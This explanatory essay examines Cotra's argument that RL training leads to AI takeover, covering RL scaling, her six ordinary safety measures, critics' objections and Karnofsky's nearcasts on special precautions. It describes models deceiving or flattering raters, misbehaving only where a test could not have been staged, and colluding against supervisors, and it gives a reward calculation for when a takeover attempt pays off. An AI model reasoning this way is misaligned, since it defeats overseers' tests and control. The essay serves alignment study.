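Laboratories' plans suggest that spending on RL is rising. Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* in January 2026 that laboratories were intensely focused on scaling up compute for RL. A September 2025 news report, cited in Barber and Denain's *State of RL envs*, said that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks.

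### What more RL buys

Repeated increases this large soon add a lot to total training compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times as much RL adds only about 9% to the total. The next tenfold increase adds 82%, and the one after that makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the rapid growth was possible only because RL started from such a low base, and that such growth will soon become impractical.

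He also estimated how much the growth in RL had improved performance. OpenAI had published charts of o1's score on a math competition against the computation used for RL and against the computation used to answer each question. From their slopes, Ord concluded that matching the gain from 100 times as much computation per question takes about 10,000 times as much RL. In an essay version, *How well does RL scale*, he checked this against a later chart, in which the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

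Epoch AI advises caution about the 10,000 figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, there were few data points, and better methods can make the curve much steeper. RL has also let models complete tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of thinking time.

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns more directly, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. With the base model and training problems fixed, they found that the success rate $R_C$ after an amount of RL compute $C$ followed an S-shaped curve:

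$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. If $B$ is 1, a run with ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ achieves 91% of the possible gain, and a run with a hundred times $C_{\text{mid}}$ achieves 99%. In their longest experiment, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to accurately predict the next 50,000.

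The ceiling on performance depended on the training method, and using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A company can therefore spend far more on RL with little improvement, or improve results considerably on the same budget by changing a detail of the method. These curves measure success at math, and a model's motives could settle much earlier or later in training than its skill does.

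The returns to RL also depend on pretraining. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a 2025 study of math training in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that larger models learned more efficiently from RL, although the advantage shrank as models grew. If a company pretrained a larger model and gave it the same amount of RL, RL would make up a smaller share of the compute but might well change the model more.

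## The assumption that developers take no special precautions

A company can take precautions no matter how much reinforcement learning (RL) it uses. Cotra concluded that AI takeover was more likely than not, but her conclusion applied only if companies took very few precautions. Besides the technical assumption that human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) scales far, she made two assumptions about how people would behave.

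The "racing forward" assumption is that AI companies try to train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat all of humanity. The "naive safety effort" assumption is that they work hard to make models behave well from day to day but take only the most basic and obvious steps against an AI takeover. Cotra said she adopted both as a starting point for discussion, not because she believed them. In her experience, conversations about the chance of a takeover tended to become arguments about how people would respond to warning signs, so she wanted to work out first what would happen if nobody took special precautions.

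In Cotra's story, Magma doesn't want Alex to lie, steal, break the law or promote extremism, so its raters penalize such behavior. When researchers notice a fault, they change the training data or the rewards, retrain Alex, and test it in new situations where it could misbehave in the same way. Cotra expected this to work well enough that Magma's tests would eventually find nothing wrong with Alex's behavior. She also expected it to fix most of the problems that could keep a model off the market, such as prejudiced remarks or a tendency to delete a customer's code. A company that cared a great deal about safety, but not about takeover in particular, could release Alex and believe it had acted responsibly.

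### Six ordinary measures

Cotra allowed Magma six safety measures that developers already used or could adopt with little change. She thought each would improve Alex's behavior but still leave it with a reason to play the training game.

| Measure | What it would improve | What could still earn Alex more reward |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from more careful, better-informed people | Alex would have less reason to mislead people who know little | Pleasing the best raters Magma can hire |
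| Changed instructions, such as asking Alex to act as a very wise and ethical person would | Answers might be more accurate and considerate | Acting as ordinary people imagine such a person would |
| Required justifications | Alex would be more honest where proof is cheap | Persuasive arguments in fields where proof is hard |
| More varied training | Alex would be less sure who was judging it | Flattery, which works on nearly everyone |
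| Adversarial training, which punishes Alex for giving in to staged temptations | Alex would be warier of real temptations | Giving in only when people could not have staged the situation |
| Training out observed faults | People would see fewer faults | Avoiding only what people might later discover |

The *Appendices* to her essay explain why better feedback would not teach Alex to be honest with everyone. Suppose sixth graders grade Alex's honesty toward third graders, ninth graders grade its honesty toward sixth graders, and so on. Alex might learn that someone better informed is always checking. But it would also know that Magma must eventually run out of better-informed people, so it could do best by always acting as though the best-informed group were judging it. If the Catholic Church of the 1400s had let only its best scholars rate Alex, Alex would still have earned higher ratings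 by agreeing with their mistaken views about the planets.

Justifications help most in math and physics, where people can check a proof or repeat a demonstration. In economics or policy, an argument can persuade clever people and still be wrong. Raters can also be mistaken about what counts as good evidence, as the Church would have been if it had trusted scripture over astronomical observations.

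Cotra expected staged temptations to make Alex pass up some misbehavior it could have gotten away with. But Magma's engineers could stage only situations they could think of, and as Alex's research went beyond what they knew, it would meet more situations they could not have invented. Lowering a score after discovering a fault would have a similar limit, because Alex could learn to care about its final score after all corrections.

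All of these replies depend on Alex looking for whatever will earn the most reward. If Magma instead had a model made up of habits and punished it often enough for misleading raters, that habit would weaken, and the model would have no general motive to look for another way to mislead them. The case against ordinary measures is therefore only as strong as the case that training produces a model that plays the training game.

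### How far the condition limits the claim

Cotra called her claim narrow but strong, and readers can easily mistake it for a forecast of the overall risk. If the chance of takeover is 60% when all three of her assumptions hold and 5% otherwise, someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that all three hold should put the overall risk at about 22%. Treating the 60% as a forecast would nearly triple that estimate.

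She still thought the assumptions could come true. Powerful models might cure diseases or give one country a military advantage, so people would want to read ambiguous evidence optimistically. If companies raced, the least cautious ones would also tend to get ahead, so the naive safety effort assumption might hold for the developers that mattered most, even if others were careful.

The line between ordinary and special measures is also somewhat arbitrary. Cotra counted a method as ordinary if developers had already used it successfully to train leading models. Human feedback had begun partly as safety research, and one reader asked why people who worried about AI takeover had worked on it. Cotra answered that it was better than fully automated rewards, that methods such as debate build on it, and that researchers needed a realistic baseline for comparing their ideas. By her definition, any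 special measure becomes ordinary once companies adopt it, so a "naive" effort in 2026 would include measures that were special in 2022.

Adversarial training is among the six ordinary measures, but the *Appendices* list it as a special one if the staged temptation is a chance to take control from humans. The difference is whether the developers are thinking about takeover. Another commenter suggested that very basic countermeasures might stop a reward-driven takeover, as long as people could recognize the dangerous actions as bad. So it is more useful to ask whether a measure removes the advantage of deceiving people than whether it counts as special.

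### Whether good behavior could come first

Some readers of Cotra's essay thought ordinary training might be enough. One argued that once a model has reliable ways of doing what people want, it is under very little pressure to start valuing reward for its own sake, because what people want and what earns reward would differ only through an operator's error or some other very rare event.

Cotra disagreed. She thought that in basically every complex episode, a model could do a little better by thinking about the reward and being slightly less than forthright, for instance by playing to a rater's political views or covering up a small flaw in its work. The critic found this fairly convincing but asked how that pressure would change the model during training. It might make the whole model pursue reward, or it might only add a reward-seeking motive to its existing habits. The critic cited research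 suggesting that a network that already does well may not switch to a better rule even when that rule is simpler.

Another reader pointed out that many bad goals would never earn extra reward in the lab, since nobody at Magma would reward Alex for hurting people or disempowering its overseers. Cotra agreed that training would not push Alex directly toward killing anyone, but said that "be honest and friendly" would not be the best policy, so it couldn't be assumed to survive. The reader replied that honesty and friendliness are made up of many smaller goals, such as being polite, not hurting anyone, and warning people when a plan will go wrong in three days, and that Alex might get some of these wrong and still learn others robustly.

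One of the better objections to Cotra's argument is that raters who are wrong about the planets will reward false answers about them, but will still penalize harm to people almost every time. For a takeover to follow, a tendency to distort the truth has to grow into a motive strong enough to override a prohibition that training has consistently reinforced. Cotra answered that a capable model reasons about new situations, and that training would direct this reasoning toward reward or something closely related to it.

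A related hope is that good habits form early and last. Adults catch children who steal, because children are bad at it, and most of those children grow up to dislike stealing even when nobody would find out. In the *Appendices*, Cotra answered that Alex might pick up other attitudes instead, such as curiosity or a dislike of repetition, and that a dislike of deception might not last if deception kept earning reward. She also thought Alex was too different from a child for the comparison to work well, because it would have read many papers about RL before receiving its first reward.

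David Wheaton made the argument about order in more detail in 2023. He put the chance that deceptive alignment would emerge by default in transformative AI at less than 1%. In his account, a deceptively aligned model must pursue goals, care about results beyond the current episode, understand what its trainers want, and know that it is in training. He argued that pretraining would give a model an understanding of instructions and ethics before it had any long-term goals, and that when later training made it pursue goals, that training would most easily direct it toward what it already understood its trainers to want.

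Wheaton also doubted that training would produce the dangerous combination by accident. Let $h$ stand for how far a model's goals extend beyond the episode and $s$ for how well it understands its training. If the advantage of deception is roughly proportional to $hs$, then

$$\frac{\partial (hs)}{\partial h} = s \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial (hs)}{\partial s} = h$$

When a model's understanding of its training and the time horizon of its goals are both zero, a small increase in either brings no advantage, so gradient descent does not favor it. Even a model that understood its training would gain nothing from a slightly longer horizon if that horizon still ended before training did.

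Wheaton thought pretraining was unlikely to produce situational awareness because knowing about one's own training doesn't help predict ordinary web pages. Models in 2026 have plenty of situational awareness, whatever its origin, so $s$ is no longer close to zero. His doubts about long-term goals have held up better, since researchers have found many broad traits in models but little sign of goals that persist from task to task.

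His estimate also covers only part of Cotra's argument. He set aside models that seek reward directly, the subject of her first branch. He also assumed that whenever a model's goal differed from the intended one, some training examples would expose the difference and correct it. But if raters share a mistake, those examples will push the model toward the answer they reward instead of the right one.

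Ngo thought Cotra's claim about reward was too strong, and so did many researchers who had seen deep learning work better than pessimistic theories predicted. For example, very large networks were expected to memorize their training data and fail on anything new, but making them even larger often improved them. Cotra replied in the *Appendices* that such successes show that training is surprisingly good at producing models that score well, which is reassuring only when scoring well also means behaving well.

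### Whether special measures would be enough

Other researchers thought Cotra had been too hopeful about what extra effort could achieve. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), a report from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that catastrophe is the default outcome even if developers take significant countermeasures. The report attributes the problem to training a model on its outward behavior at all, because many different goals lead to the same behavior in training and so earn the same reward.

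In one of its examples, people train an AI to make money legally and punish it when it steals. The AI might learn to want money made legally, or it might learn to want money and, separately, to reject actions that look like theft. Both versions behave the same way in training, but only the second would later hire someone else to break the law. The report compares this to a chess program trained to win while keeping its bishops far apart. If the program has learned the constraint only as a rule of thumb for choosing which moves to examine, a deeper search will find a win that violates the constraint.

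Nothing in these examples requires a mistaken rating, so more accurate ratings would do little to prevent them.

The report applies to AI systems that can do research on the scale of the Manhattan Project. According to the report, such systems would have to choose actions for their distant results and learn a great deal along the way. Models have now done a week of largely autonomous genomics without showing signs of a lasting goal, but that is far less than years of work by thousands of people. The report expresses fair confidence in most of its individual claims, but says that some sections probably contain mistakes, possibly ones that would change its conclusions. Its argument gives a good reason not to trust behavior alone. But inferring that "the wrong goal is likely" because "many goals fit the data" has the same weakness as Cotra's argument about benevolent goals, since training may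 favor some of those goals over others.

### Karnofsky's nearcasts

Cotra left the special measures to Karnofsky, who examined them in a series of "nearcasts", analyses of what people should do if transformative AI arrives very soon in a world otherwise much like today's. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) kept Magma and its training recipe but dropped the naive safety effort. His Magma expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. It then has six months to two years for special measures before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system.

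Magma may cause a catastrophe if it deploys a misaligned model, but if it holds back, a less careful company may deploy one instead. Karnofsky thought Magma should try to build models safe enough to help with the problem, for example by doing alignment research, finding security flaws before misaligned systems can use them, or producing evidence of danger that would persuade others to slow down.

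He wanted Magma to train for honesty, willingness to be changed or shut down, and what he called legibility. If Magma asked for a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as the best available, a model could send factory workers a list of steps with only an assurance that they will work. A legible model would instead explain the engineering well enough for a human team to finish the design, so the team could judge the plan without having to trust the model.

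Several of Karnofsky's proposals concern how to reward the right behavior. Magma could divide a hard task into pieces small enough for people to judge, have models argue opposite sides of a question, or reward a model partly for what its internal activity shows. It could also train limited models by rewarding plans that people approve of, rather than the plans' results, much as Stuhlmüller and Byun had suggested. Another proposal was to have models with different abilities and incentives check one another. Karnofsky considered it a major open question whether such models would instead cooperate against their human supervisors.

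Other proposals deal with situations that training doesn't cover. Magma could find the worst 1% of cases and train away Alex's bad behavior in them, then do the same for the worst 1% of those cases, and so on. After five rounds, it would in a sense have trained out the worst $0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$ of the behavior Alex would show in a long enough training run. Karnofsky warned that the risk after release could be much higher, because Alex would meet opportunities that never came up in training.

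Still, enough staged opportunities might leave Alex permanently unsure whether an opportunity was real. Suppose again that Alex gets 0.8 for cooperating and 1 for a successful takeover, and that it gets −1 for falling for a staged opportunity. If takeover attempts always succeed when the opportunity is real, attempting one is the better choice only if Alex is more than 90% sure that the opportunity is real. With a penalty of −10, it would have to be more than 98% sure. Karnofsky hoped that experiments on weaker models might eventually support a safety claim of this form, with a measured limit on how confident a model could become that an opportunity was real.

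*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes raising the reward for cooperation instead. A hungry dog that spots spilled food is less inclined to help its trainer, so developers might do better to keep a reward-motivated AI satisfied. In the example above, raising the reward for cooperation from 0.8 to 0.99 raises the required confidence from 90% to 99.5%, even with the smaller penalty. Cotra had pointed out that Magma can't give every attempt the maximum reward, because training needs differences between attempts. But rewards could still vary between 0.98 and 1, and Magma could compensate for the smaller differences with larger updates. The idea fails if the model always wants more reward than any company could give it.

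Karnofsky also wanted Magma to look for evidence that its methods were failing. It could re-examine work that had passed its usual checks, with 100 times the effort. It could also give a model full control of a virtual world worth $10 million in computing time, after promising to run that world to the end whatever the model did. A model that wanted power would then have a reason to take it and no punishment to fear. If such a test found a problem, he thought Magma should look for a fundamental improvement and warn other companies, rather than simply punish the behavior and move on as the naive Magma would have done.

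Karnofsky had little sympathy for estimates that put the chance of takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%. He thought much of the risk depended on how cautious the companies were and on whether models became far more capable than the people and systems supervising them. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he likewise rejected the view that humanity is doomed if transformative AI comes before anyone has solved alignment.

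A later nearcast, *Success without dignity*, was more optimistic about the shortest route to transformative AI. Models at the time had a great deal of pretraining and only tiny amounts of RL. Karnofsky thought this would give them many human-like concepts, and that developers might be able to make such a small amount of RL very accurate, so that models would have few chances to gain by deception. That reason for optimism is weaker now that companies have greatly increased their use of RL.

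### Precautions in 2025 and 2026

The leading companies now do more than Cotra's naive Magma. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. The frameworks list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company intends to have in place before deploying a model with those capabilities. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its framework to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. That month California passed a law requiring large developers to publish a framework.

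Companies also test directly for misalignment. Anthropic has published alignment assessments alongside major models since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and that summer Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic's investigators examine models' internal activity as well as their behavior, which Cotra had listed as a special measure. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some models before release. These efforts resemble what Karnofsky called testing and threat assessment. However, models now identify situations as possible tests so often that good results are hard to interpret.

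The precautions have not always worked. Karnofsky had suggested that Magma might keep models in training off the internet. Anthropic assessed the four incidents in September 2026 and published its findings. In these incidents, the instructions described the models as isolated from the internet, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Competition has also shaped the frameworks. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment. Even so, this is close to the pressure Cotra described, in which the least cautious developer influences what everyone else does.

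Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, doubted that pressure was the whole explanation. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, the host, Rob Wiblin, reports that Karnofsky rejected the idea of a race in which everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to continue. If some developers want to go fast, an agreement to slow down would be harder to reach than that idea suggests. Karnofsky also argued that a leading company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that its competitors might copy. He put the odds of things going well at about 50%, even if people remained reckless, and said they were taking far more risk than they should.

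On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In internal tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

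Holding back a release is a real precaution, and Cotra's Magma did not take it. But "racing forward" mainly refers to training, and both companies had trained these models before they knew how to release them safely. Copies doing research inside a company could also begin the rapid progress that Cotra expected after deployment. Her lab phase was relatively safe because Alex could affect little outside Magma's servers, which is no longer true of a model that helps design its successors.

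Paul Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Cotra's essay describes the same mechanism, but his statement isn't independent support for her argument, because she named him as the person who had most influenced her views on alignment. His statement does go further than hers in that he was talking about the actual world, with the frameworks and assessments already in place, while she described what would happen if developers took only obvious precautions.

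Cotra's assumption that developers would race forward is closer to being true than her assumption that they would make only a naive safety effort. Developers have kept training stronger models through a year of serious incidents, though nobody has yet had to decide whether to stop at a model known to be capable of defeating humanity. The naive safety effort now only partly describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three plan for models that resist human control, but they still rely heavily on rewarding good behavior and training out bad behavior. The assumption could become true again in the way Cotra feared if a developer with weaker precautions took the lead.
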